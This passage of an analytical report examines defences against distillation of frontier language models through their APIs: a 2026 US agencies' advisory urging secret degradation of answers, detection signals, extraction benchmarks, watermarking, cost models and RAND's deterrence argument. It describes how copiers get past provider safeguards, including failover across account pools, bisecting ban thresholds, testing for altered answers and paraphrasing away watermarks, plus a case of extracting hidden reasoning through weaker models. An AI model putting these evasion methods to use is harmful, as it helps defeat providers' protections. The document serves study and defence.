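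The same appeals process would work for suspected extraction, except that the provider would tell the customer more. OpenAI's reply to the business software developer did not include the prompt or the rule at issue. A provider that suspects extraction could name the type of behaviour, such as repeated requests for hidden reasoning, while keeping the exact threshold private. An honest developer could fix the problem from that description, and most copiers would learn only what they already knew.

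## Altered answers, as US agencies advised in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) advised AI companies to subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive. This restriction depends on customers not knowing about it, so they cannot appeal against it. The advice appears in the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that accused six Chinese developers of copying American models.

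### What the agencies recommend

In the advisory, the agencies ask companies to take three immediate actions: improve detection, alter the answers suspects receive, and share evidence with cloud platforms and API resellers. For detection, they tell companies to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, accounts that send as much traffic as a large business, and usage that doesn't fit the customer's subscription. Subscriptions cost a flat monthly fee, and the agencies say Chinese developers save money by buying premium ones in bulk and sharing them among teams.

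Other signs include round-the-clock use, accounts that act in coordination, and sudden changes in identifying metadata, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The metadata may become less useful because the operators' systems now automatically strip identifying details from requests. Anthropic relied partly on such details to identify MiniMax and Moonshot.

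Honest customers can produce all these signs. A programmer may leave a coding agent running overnight, and many people subscribe because they have already used up a free allowance. Suppose 200,000 honest people subscribe in a month and 2% of them reach maximum usage immediately. If copiers open 1,000 subscriptions and all of these also reach maximum usage immediately, only 20% of the 5,000 flagged accounts belong to copiers. A flag with that accuracy would justify a small check at most. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) also warns that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals.

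Help Net Security lists several ways to make answers less useful to suspected copiers. A provider can limit how deeply the model reasons, reach the same correct information by a different line of reasoning, or vary the style from answer to answer. It can also send the requests to a weaker model without saying so. Varying the changes helps because a copier could recognise a constant one, such as a missing last step, and perhaps repair it. None of these methods requires the model to state anything false.

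The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which here means adding controlled noise to the model's outputs. Stronger noise makes the answers less accurate, so they advise combining it with rate limits and monitoring. Rate limits help because someone copying the model could otherwise ask the same question 100 times and take the most common answer, which removes most of the noise. Differential privacy is also poorly suited to preventing extraction, because it limits what someone can learn from an answer about any one item in the training data, and a model's skill at maths doesn't depend on any one item.

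It is less clear how sure a provider should be before it alters answers. The advisory's summary recommends altering answers for "suspected malicious distillation attempts". *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the target as high-confidence requests. Help Net Security uses "suspected" for the switch to a weaker model and "confirmed" for secretly altering answers. The level of certainty required affects how many honest customers get worse answers. If a provider secretly alters the answers of 10,000 accounts, 5,000 of them belong to honest customers at 50% precision, and 100 do at 99%.

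The advisory also contains mistakes, so readers should be careful with its details. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could use without an API account because OpenAI published the weights. These may be drafting errors, and they don't clear either company. But if a provider acts on the agencies' information in secret, the suspect won't know to point out such errors.

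### Why a provider might keep the change secret

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the agencies advise secrecy because a copier who learned of the weaker model would find a way around it. A visible block also helps a copier find the threshold that triggers it. Suppose a provider suspends any account that sends more than a certain number of requests a day, and the copier knows only that the limit is between 100 and 10,000. By halving the range with each new account, the copier can find the limit to within about 80 requests using seven accounts. The copier's other accounts can then stay below it.

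Blocking an account may also barely slow the copier. The advisory describes automated failover, in which the copier's software switches to another access route as soon as one closes. Alibaba similarly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. If the account stays open and keeps replying with altered answers, the failover software has no error to react to, and the copier keeps paying for data that is worth less than it seems. If the copier finds out, it has to doubt the answers from all its other accounts, including those the provider never suspected.

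SecureWorld points out that the advisory has made the tactic public, so honest heavy users may now wonder whether their own answers are getting worse. Copiers can read the advisory too, but it doesn't tell them which accounts get altered answers, so publication weakens the argument for secrecy without defeating it.

### What it does to a customer who isn't copying

An honest customer who receives altered answers may never notice, while a suspended one knows at once and can appeal. A provider may therefore need stronger evidence to alter answers than to suspend an account. Suppose a wrongly suspended customer gets the account back after two days, while a customer secretly moved to a weaker model loses half the value of the service for 60 days. The second customer loses the equivalent of 30 days of service, 15 times as much. In the earlier example, where a wrong suspension did ten times as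 much harm as a correct one did good, suspension needed 91% precision. If altering answers does 15 times the harm and the same good, it needs over 99%. Even if it did five times as much good as suspension, it would need about 97%.

Some altered answers would reach people unknown to the provider. Anthropic found that one proxy network mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. If a provider alters everything such an account receives, it also alters the answers to a student or programmer using the reseller. In Moonshot's relay, Kimi users received Claude's replies without knowing it, so they would have received altered answers too and thought that Kimi was getting worse.

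The agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, saying providers should tell them when a model changes. Evaluators need to know because they test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network. If a provider secretly gave them a weaker model, they might report that the stronger one was safe. They are also easy to mistake for copiers, like the teams in earlier sections that run maths benchmarks.

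But the provider can only warn evaluators it knows about. An evaluator may prefer to use an ordinary account under another name, to check that the company doesn't treat its testers better than its customers, and would then get no warning. A university team comparing models could also publish a wrong score without anyone noticing, unless it had registered with every provider beforehand. Registration would give copiers a reason to pose as researchers.

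In Codex, OpenAI already moves some flagged users to a weaker model and tells them how to regain access. This weakens the argument for secretly altering answers on the grounds that the likely alternative is a ban. A small firm would probably prefer two weeks of shorter explanations to losing its product overnight, particularly if the answers stay correct. But under OpenAI's approach it would also keep its product, and it would know what had happened.

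A provider could also reduce the harm to honest customers without warning suspects at the time. Its terms could say that it sometimes alters answers. It could set a limit of, say, 14 days, after which it must suspend the account, ask for verification or restore normal service. Customers it cleared could then get an explanation and a refund. The random review suggested earlier for bans could also show how many accounts given altered answers belonged to honest customers. An honest customer would still have up to two weeks of work to redo, so the provider should be able to show that the alterations do real damage to copiers.

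### What altered answers did to a student model

*DistillGuard* (March 2026) tested this by changing a teacher model's answers before a student model trained on them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode turned off. It answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that already followed instructions well. Every version of the student trained the same way on the same prompts, so only the answers differed.

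The experiments tested nine changes to the answers. Three used another model to paraphrase them, lightly or heavily. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones written by the teacher model. Two cut the answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. The last removed the working and left only the result, such as "42" for a maths problem.

The table shows the student's scores after training on four versions of the answers. The maths test had 500 competition problems and the programming test had 164 tasks. Another model scored the conversation test from 1 to 10.

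| Change to the teacher's answers | Maths | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | above 91.5% | within 3% of 8.20 |
| 30% wrong answers | within 4% of 67.8% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Working removed | 31.4% | above 91.5% | at most 7% lower |

Only removing the working did the student much harm. It cut the maths score by more than half but didn't hurt programming, probably because finished code already shows how to solve the problem. Paraphrasing had no consistent effect at any strength. The gain from 67.8% to 69.4% is eight more problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

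Wrong answers may hurt honest customers more than the copier. When a provider corrupts 30% of its answers, a customer loses about 30% of the correct ones. In the experiments, a student model trained on the corrupted answers lost 7% of its conversation score and almost nothing on maths or programming. At 5%, the lowest rate tested, a pharmacist who asks 20 questions a day would get an average of one deliberately false answer a day. A provider that secretly did this to a wrongly suspected customer could cause serious injury.

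Removing the working harms honest customers less, at least when they need only the result. A program that sorts invoices doesn't need an explanation for each one. But a student learning algebra would lose the useful part of the answer, and an engineer would find it harder to spot an error in a calculation.

The agencies' suggestion to limit the depth of reasoning is closest to the one change that worked. Their suggestions to vary the style or the line of reasoning look more like paraphrasing, which had almost no effect on the student model in these tests. These results suggest that changes honest customers would barely notice would also do little to hinder copiers.

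The experiments have several limits. Both models belong to the same family, which may make it easier for the student to learn from the teacher. A copy of the student's starting model also did the paraphrasing, so it may have rewritten the answers in a style the student found easy to learn. The main measure divides the student's score by its score without the defence, and doesn't subtract what the student could already do. If the student could already solve 60% of the maths problems, a defence that stopped it learning anything from the teacher would still leave it with 88% of the undefended score, and look weak.

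A provider could also rewrite answers to make them bad for training, which ordinary paraphrasing doesn't try to do. Trace rewriting does this to the model's reasoning. It keeps the result correct but changes the steps, for instance by merging several into one, so that a student model learns less from them. A related method steers the model, as it writes, towards words that make a student trained on the answer do worse, but Diao and colleagues warn that this can lower the quality of the answers honest users see. Trace rewriting has the same problem when a customer reads the steps. It also works less well against a copier with a capable model of its own, which can try to work out the missing steps and keep the attempts that reach the correct result.

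### The copier's quality checks

The deliberately simple copier in *DistillGuard* asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. *DistillGuard* argues that a defence that fails against this copier will also fail against a better one. Success against it doesn't show that a defence would stop a better copier, so the large fall in maths performance after the working was removed shows only what happens to a copier who doesn't look at the data. Anyone who looked would see at once that the working was missing.

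According to the agencies' advisory, copiers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect providers' countermeasures. A copier that can check answers can drop the wrong ones before training. If 30% are wrong, it needs about 43% more requests to collect the same number of good answers, and if 5% are wrong, it needs only about 5% more. Maths results and computer programs are the easiest to check. Essays and advice are harder, which may be why wrong answers lowered only the conversation score.

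The copier can also test the provider with questions whose answers it already knows. If the strong model answers 90% of them correctly and a weaker replacement answers 70%, about 30 questions are enough to notice the switch nine times out of ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the provider instead keeps the strong model and makes 5% of its correct answers wrong, the score falls only to 85.5%, and the copier needs about 440 questions. The subtler change is much harder to notice, but it spoils much less of the copier's data.

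A provider can hide altered answers more easily from a network that spreads its work thinly. Each account in Moonshot's relay sent about 56 requests in ten days, so the operator couldn't have put 440 test questions through each one without changing how the account behaved. The operator could instead spread 440 questions over the whole network, which would reveal the alteration if the provider had altered answers on every account. If the provider had altered answers on only some accounts, the test would be less likely to detect it and wouldn't identify which ones.

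By the same numbers, secrecy looks worse for honest customers. A large AI developer can afford regular tests on every access route, and its software may drop a weakened route for poor quality without anyone working out why. A dentist's office that uses a chatbot to write letters has no test questions and no second route to compare, so it is much more likely to keep using the weaker answers for months.

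### Making answers less useful without suspecting anyone

The sampling method that Diao and colleagues published in May 2026 avoids part of this conflict because every customer still gets the model's normal answers. It coordinates the random numbers used to generate replies to similar questions across accounts. In five tests, this removed 19% to 44% of the student models' improvement (see the section on proof of work and QUEEN).

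The researchers define "lossless" by two conditions that apply to each account separately. Each reply must have the same probability as it would without the defence, and an account's replies must be independent of one another. Both conditions hold because the defence never reuses random numbers for the same account within a group of similar questions, so someone who asks for five slogans still gets five different ones.

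Their simplest version ignores the questions, and the model's tenth reply to one account uses the same random numbers as its tenth reply to any other. If 1,000 accounts each request 100 replies, the copier receives 100,000 replies but only 100 different ones, so the extra accounts don't help. In the standard theory the researchers use, the bound on the gap between a student model's performance in training and on new cases shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples. The copier's bound is therefore about 32 times larger than it would be with 100,000 different replies.

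Real questions weaken the effect because they differ from each other, and the researchers' result with such questions depends on how narrow the copier's subject is. The teacher in their language tests, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was far larger than *DistillGuard*'s, and the three students came from different developers and had seven or eight billion parameters each. A separate test with image generators split the requests among 50 accounts, and the student's pictures also got worse.

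A copier can recover by sending more requests from each account, since replies within an account stay independent. But the extra requests bring each account closer to triggering the limits and detectors that networks avoid by spreading requests thinly across accounts. The method therefore works well alongside restrictions that tighten with usage. A provider could also tell customers that it uses the method, because only the key that generates the random numbers has to stay secret.

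The guarantee doesn't cover how similar honest users' replies are to each other. Two pupils in the same class, each using their own account, might ask their first question about the causes of the First World War and receive nearly the same essay. Each essay would be as good as one written without the defence, but a teacher might accuse one pupil of copying the other. A provider could avoid this by leaving some randomness unshared, as the researchers did in their image tests, though this should also give a copier more varied data.

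Watermarking is another option that leaves answers usable. The provider builds a faint statistical pattern into the model's choice of words, which readers don't notice but software can detect. Diao and colleagues cite work by Sander and colleagues (2024), who found that traces of the pattern survive in a student model trained on watermarked text, even when that text is only a small part of its training data. A provider could watermark the answers to a suspected account instead of making them worse. A wrongly suspected customer would lose very little, although most watermarks do slightly change the model's word choices. Watermarks don't stop anyone from training on the answers, but they give the provider evidence to use later if it can get text from the finished student model. That is easiest when the copier sells access to its model or publishes the weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.

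## What restrictions leave open: a benchmark across attacks and RAND's cost argument

Altered answers, watermarks and bans protect a model only if they change the copy that results. Providers mostly publish figures from their own servers, such as the number of accounts closed or Anthropic's estimate that harvested data fell by 90 to 99%. But a copier who collects less from one provider may still train an equally good student model, because the missing data would have added little or came from another source.

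### Ten defences and several ways of copying

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of six extraction attacks and ten defences. It tests whether a defence that works against one kind of attack also works against others. Two of the researchers, Shuze Liu and Yushun Dong, also built the June 2026 detector. Earlier studies differed in their models, questions and numbers of queries, so a strong result could come from easy conditions. The benchmark keeps these the same within each comparison, with 1,000 queries in most tests.

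It divides extraction into four stages. The copier first chooses or writes questions, then sends them to the teacher and collects the answers, then trains the student. In the fourth stage, testers measure the result. Detectors apply at the first stage, and altering or watermarking answers applies at the second. Some defences check the finished student for traces of the teacher. The provider has no control over the training.

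The attacks differ in how they get questions and train the student. SeqKD, the simplest, takes questions from a shared pool and trains the student to imitate the answers. Four in five questions in the pool are real chat messages, and the rest come from public sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. SODA uses the same answers but trains the student to prefer them to its own. LoRD and GAD also use the pool but train the student in more elaborate ways. Model Leeching puts pool questions into templates and keeps only the bare answers. QEDKS starts with three questions on a subject and generates 997 more, about half of them follow-ups to the teacher's replies.

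The researchers measured the student's average accuracy on six public tests, how closely its replies matched the teacher's on 3,000 other prompts, and how often it repeated itself. No attack was best on all three measures. Model Leeching came within 0.1 points of the highest accuracy (61.1%), but its replies were the least like the teacher's. A provider that looks only for models whose replies resemble its own model's could miss a copy that solves the same problems.

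The benchmark tested the defences with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The table covers the six defences that detect queries or try to make answers worse for training. ADS, described in the previous section, steers the teacher's choice of words, and DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer, which produces those words.

| Defence | What the figures measure | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
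|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 detector | Hostile batches flagged | 0% | 100% | Same queries as SeqKD |
| SEAT | Hostile batches flagged | 5% | 100% | Same queries as SeqKD |
| PRADA | Hostile batches flagged | 5% | 0% | Same queries as SeqKD |
| ADS | Change in the student's accuracy, in points | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | Change in the student's accuracy, in points | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace rewriting | Change in the student's accuracy, in points | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

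The June detector, SEAT and ADS all had a clear effect on QEDKS and almost none on the other attacks. The reason is fairly clear for SEAT and the June detector. SEAT looks for pairs of similar queries and the June detector looks for an unusual mix of queries, and QEDKS produces both because it generates hundreds of questions from three. SeqKD sends mostly real chat messages, which give the detectors little to find. PRADA, which its developers built to detect copiers who alter pictures in fixed steps, failed against both kinds of text query.

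These detection results come from small samples. Each batch held 50 queries, while the June detector normally scores 1,500, so it might do better against SeqKD with more data. The researchers measured false alarms on only four honest batches. PRADA's reported false positive rate of 25% means it flagged one of them, and a detector that flagged none could still have a true false positive rate of around 50%.

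The accuracy results have a different problem, because the students may have had little to learn. In a separate test on Llama models, a SeqKD student scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Since a hundred times as many answers made almost no difference, the student probably had most of that score before training, though the paper doesn't report that baseline. A defence can't remove a gain that never happened, so the small changes in the table are weak evidence of how ADS or trace rewriting would affect a campaign of 16 million exchanges. Sampling error alone is about half a point for each average, so only the 3.5-point fall is clearly more than chance.

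### Evidence from the finished copy

The other four defences try to prove where a student came from. The previous section suggested using watermarks this way, but the benchmark gives reasons to doubt it. The detector for Sander and colleagues' watermarking method gave a p-value, the chance of seeing so strong a match in a model with no watermark. The p-value was about one in 40 million for the QEDKS student trained on watermarked answers, but it was almost exactly the same for a QEDKS student trained on ordinary answers. Anyone relying on the detector would have wrongly accused the second student's developer.

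With SeqKD, the p-values were 0.32 with the watermark and 0.36 without, which is no evidence either way. With SODA, the student trained without the watermark looked more suspicious than the one trained with it. The other two watermarks did no better overall. A student trained on more than 1,000 answers might pick up a stronger mark, but a provider should still test its detector on models it knows to be innocent before accusing anyone.

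The tenth defence, DuFFin, gives a suspect model 508 multiple-choice questions and counts how often it picks the same option as the teacher. The three copies matched the teacher 25%, 25% and 47% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, included as a comparison model that was not a copy, matched it 71% of the time. The resemblance is not surprising, since Alibaba made both that model and the teacher, but the test would have identified the wrong model as a copy.

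The researchers also let the copier rewrite the watermarked answers before training, either by paraphrasing them or by translating them into French and back. Translation lowered the student's accuracy by 5 to 11 points, and paraphrasing lowered it by at most 4. Both weakened the watermark of Sander and colleagues, though in this test it left little trace in the student even without rewriting.

### What the tests assume about the copier

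Kurmanji, Au, Shen and Lane had called for testing attacks and defenses together in a June 2026 position paper, *Benchmarking unauthorized distillation should be attack-defense co-evaluation under API constraints*. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper proposes separating four things: how a copier acquires answers, how well a student model learns from a fixed set of them, how well the provider detects the activity, and what happens when the provider intervenes. It includes no experiments.

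The separation matters because success at one step can hide failure at another. A detector that flags every hostile batch achieves little if the provider takes a month to act, and an attack that trains an excellent student model is no threat if it needs more queries than any provider would allow. The October benchmark covers the first three parts but not the fourth. None of its attackers faces a lower rate limit, a demand for documents or a ban halfway through. The closest to such a test is Khilar's simulation of how much more a student model learns when the provider waits for a stricter alarm.

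*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) finds that assumptions about what the copier can do can also change the conclusion about whether ADS works. The paper distinguishes the number of calls a copier can make from the number of different questions it has. A copier with 1,000 questions and 1,000 calls gets one answer to each question, while one with 10,000 calls can ask each question ten times and keep the best answer. The paper tests ADS under both kinds of limit, and with an API that lets customers write the start of the model's reply.

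Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that most tests also stop too early, because a real copier would go on to train the student by reinforcement learning. Some defences that looked effective straight after distillation failed after this second stage. The researchers also found that simple attacks on closed models, using data that is easy to get from current APIs, improved reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces.

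That result bears on OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to protect hidden reasoning. If a student can reach the same level from summaries and ordinary answers plus some practice, a copier could lose 99% of the traces but little skill. OpenAI's study supports this, since exact traces helped less after reinforcement learning. Anthropic's experiment with full traces is evidence against it, but the published account doesn't mention any further training. Javaheri and colleagues think that defences that work on whole batches of answers could do better than those that work on each answer alone. The sampling method of Diao and colleagues, which makes answers similar across accounts, is one such defence.

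### RAND's argument

Technical measures may not deter distillation even if they make it materially more expensive or the resulting model substantially worse. *Countering Model Distillation*, published by the American research organisation RAND on 2 September 2026, starts from the premise that distillation is a growing threat to the American lead in frontier AI. Its central premise is that neither effect is likely to change the incentives that make distillation attractive. RAND concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to deter it and that governments might need broader policy tools.

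The first premise is open to dispute. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that distillation explains less of China's recent progress than many in Washington would like to believe, and attributes DeepSeek's January 2025 efficiency gain mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning. If that is right, a copier has less to gain than RAND supposes, so it is easier to deter, but there is also less reason to deter it.

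Raising the cost of copying deters a copier only when copying costs more than it is worth, which is roughly what the copier would otherwise spend to develop the same skill. Just Security makes the point more strongly, saying that private defences alone can't change the incentives of Chinese developers, who gain a lot from these campaigns and pay very little. Whether that is right depends on how large the gains and costs are.

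### A simple cost model

Let N be the number of useful answers the copier wants, b the share of requests the provider blocks, p the price of a request, a the cost of a replacement account, and m the number of requests an account sends before the provider closes it. The cost of collecting the data is

C = N ÷ (1 − b) × (p + a ÷ m)

D is the cost of developing the same skill independently, and q is the share of that skill the student fails to learn because the answers were altered. Copying is financially worthwhile when C is less than (1 − q) × D.

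The inputs here are illustrative. N is 16 million, the number of exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, and p is two cents, for 2,000 tokens at the price used earlier. An account costs $20 and sends 670 requests, which adds about three cents to each request. With nothing blocked, the data costs $0.8 million. The table shows the cost when the defences change one or two at a time and compares it with three guesses at D.

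| Defence | Cost of copying | If D is $5 million | If D is $50 million | If D is $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | $0.8 million | Copying is cheaper | Copying is cheaper | Copying is cheaper |
| 50% blocked | $1.6 million | Copying is cheaper | Copying is cheaper | Copying is cheaper |
| Accounts cost $200 | $5.1 million | About equal | Copying is cheaper | Copying is cheaper |
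| 90% blocked | $8 million | Copying costs more | Copying is cheaper | Copying is cheaper |
| 90% blocked, and accounts last a tenth as long | $51 million | Copying costs more | About equal | Copying is cheaper |
| 99% blocked | $80 million | Copying costs more | Copying costs more | Copying is cheaper |

The cost of independent development determines whether the measures in the table deter copying. None of them deters the copier when that cost is $500 million, but almost any serious measure does when it is $5 million. RAND's premise is therefore right for skills that are expensive to develop and doubtful for cheap ones.

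Of the things a provider controls, the share blocked raises the copier's cost the most, and nearly all of the increase comes at the high end. Raising the share from 0 to 50% adds $0.8 million, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds $72 million. The measures also multiply each other's effects, so the combination in the fifth row costs the copier far more than either measure alone. That combination would take 2.4 million accounts, and a copier might run out of people to recruit before it ran out of money.

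Making the copy worse is less effective. With D at $50 million and the data at $0.8 million, altered answers would have to destroy over 98% of the copy's value to make it not worth buying, but the sampling method of Diao and colleagues removed at most 44% of what student models learned.

The model overstates how much the defences cost the copier, because it charges full price for blocked requests, which usually produce no output to pay for. A more serious problem is that providers have reported figures near 99% only for hidden reasoning, as in OpenAI's November test. Nobody can block 99% of the requests for ordinary maths solutions without also blocking students and teachers. A copier can therefore give up on the traces, train on ordinary answers and add some reinforcement learning, which Javaheri and colleagues say works about as well. This costs the $0.8 million in the first row plus the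 cost of the reinforcement learning.

No one has published a good figure for D. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives a reported training cost of roughly $6 million for DeepSeek's R1 model, which would put D in the first column. But Help Net Security reports that the US agencies dispute a similar figure of $5.6 million because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data. The figure also excludes the research that led up to training. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the agencies say distillation greatly shortens development and cuts spending on training, but the report gives no amounts.

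Money may also be the wrong unit. ARI, an American advocacy group, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfang, saying that his company's problem "has never been funding, but the export control on advanced chips". A company that can't buy the chips for its own research doesn't have the option of spending D. It would then pay far more than $0.8 million for data that saves it computing time, and the last column is the right one to use. It would still need chips to train the student.

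This is why people who accept RAND's conclusion want penalties from outside the API. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank memo, suggests that the government consider putting the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them, and assess the case for sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property. In the model, such penalties add an expected loss to C. A developer that sees a 10% chance of losing $500 million in sales expects to lose $50 million, over 60 times its bill in the first row. But penalties require evidence good enough to identify the right company, and outsiders can't yet check the providers' evidence. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* urges caution about hasty policy of this kind.

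### Other routes to the same answers

The model includes only one provider, but copiers can use several. The agencies' advisory lists variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. It describes central systems that send each request through whichever API, cloud platform or reseller has quota left. According to the advisory, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. When one provider raises b for its own API, the copier's actual cost is that of the cheapest route still open.

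Providers also disagree about which companies to accept as customers. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Export rules don't cover these subsidiaries. Google says it allows service in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI says it allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its services where it can enforce its protections, and it has suspended API users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. A company that can open an account in its own name with one provider doesn't need to create 25,000 false accounts with another.

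Purchased conversation logs, like the transcripts SenseTime bought, are the hardest route to close. The conversations took place through legitimate accounts, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out, so neither detection nor blocking helps. If a broker charged one cent a conversation, 16 million would cost $160,000, a fifth of the cost in the first row, and the buyer would have no accounts to replace. However, the buyer can't choose the questions, and the logs don't include hidden reasoning.

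The law offers little against a buyer of logs. Tiwari (2026) explains in *Learning or Extraction?* that a provider's terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so a company that buys the outputs from a broker may breach no contract. Copyright doesn't help, because American courts require a human author. Trade secret law is more promising against direct extraction. In one American case, the defendants had a hacker's bot collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and the court held that taking so many by bot was improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Tiwari thinks a court might extend this to distillation, though it is an open question whether copying within the access a provider has sold could ever count as improper. She wants Congress to write a narrow rule aimed at the method and scale of extraction.

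Restrictions can also backfire. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users move between channels that society can monitor and channels it can't when the relative cost changes, and when such a change steers people as intended, does little, or backfires. Identity checks could well backfire. Suppose stricter checks send 10,000 honest programmers without the right documents to proxy resellers. Since some resellers also sell their customers' conversations, the checks would give copiers a new supply of logs.

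### What sharing information adds

A provider can counter some of this movement by telling other providers what it has seen. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI gave its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government information-sharing channels. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI also gives other model providers indicators of compromise, which are details that identify a hostile account or network.

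Sharing account details between providers has a modest effect in the cost model. If one $20 identity opens accounts at three providers, each account costs under $7, and the data in the first row costs about $0.5 million. If a ban at one provider also closes the other two accounts, the cost goes back to $0.8 million. That increase is useful, but it doesn't change anyone's decision in the table.

Sharing methods is likely to be much more useful. In early July, outside researchers took encrypted reasoning from strong OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and fed it to weaker models from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. After the providers acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer launch the same attacks. One report therefore led to fixes on three services, and a fix harms honest customers much less than a mistaken ban that spreads to three companies.

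In April testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) favoured sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse because both also help against other threats. She worried about measures that would draw resources away from those threats. She also warned companies against using intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand the risks. Her warning applies to the figures missing from earlier sections, such as success rates and mistaken bans.

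The Frontier Model Forum represents developers, so its exchanges don't by themselves reach the resellers and data brokers who handle much of this trade. Developers can pressure the cloud platforms and aggregators they sell through, but they lack that leverage over data brokers.

### What delay is worth

RAND argues that technical measures alone won't remove the incentive, but they can still have value. Another RAND paper, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), helps show why. It describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring.

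Restrictions that raise the cost of copying a skill make copiers with smaller budgets wait longer. Suppose the cost halves every year and a criminal group can spend $1 million. If copying the skill costs $0.8 million, the group can do it today. If providers block 90% of the group's requests, the cost rises to $8 million and the group has to wait three years. A developer with $100 million to spend doesn't have to wait in either case. The cost model treats the copier as a single rich company, the kind of copier that restrictions affect least.

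The weakness in this argument is that a rich company can publish the weights of its copied model, and the criminal group can then download them for free, as it can with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Restrictions therefore delay everyone's access to a skill only until the first developer releases an open model that has it.

Even that shorter delay can help if someone uses the time. The clearest case is cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first. If extraction takes a copier three months longer, the vetted defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak programme have three more months to find and repair flaws before an unprotected copy circulates. The benefit depends on how many flaws they fix in that time, which none of the providers' figures on distillation measure.
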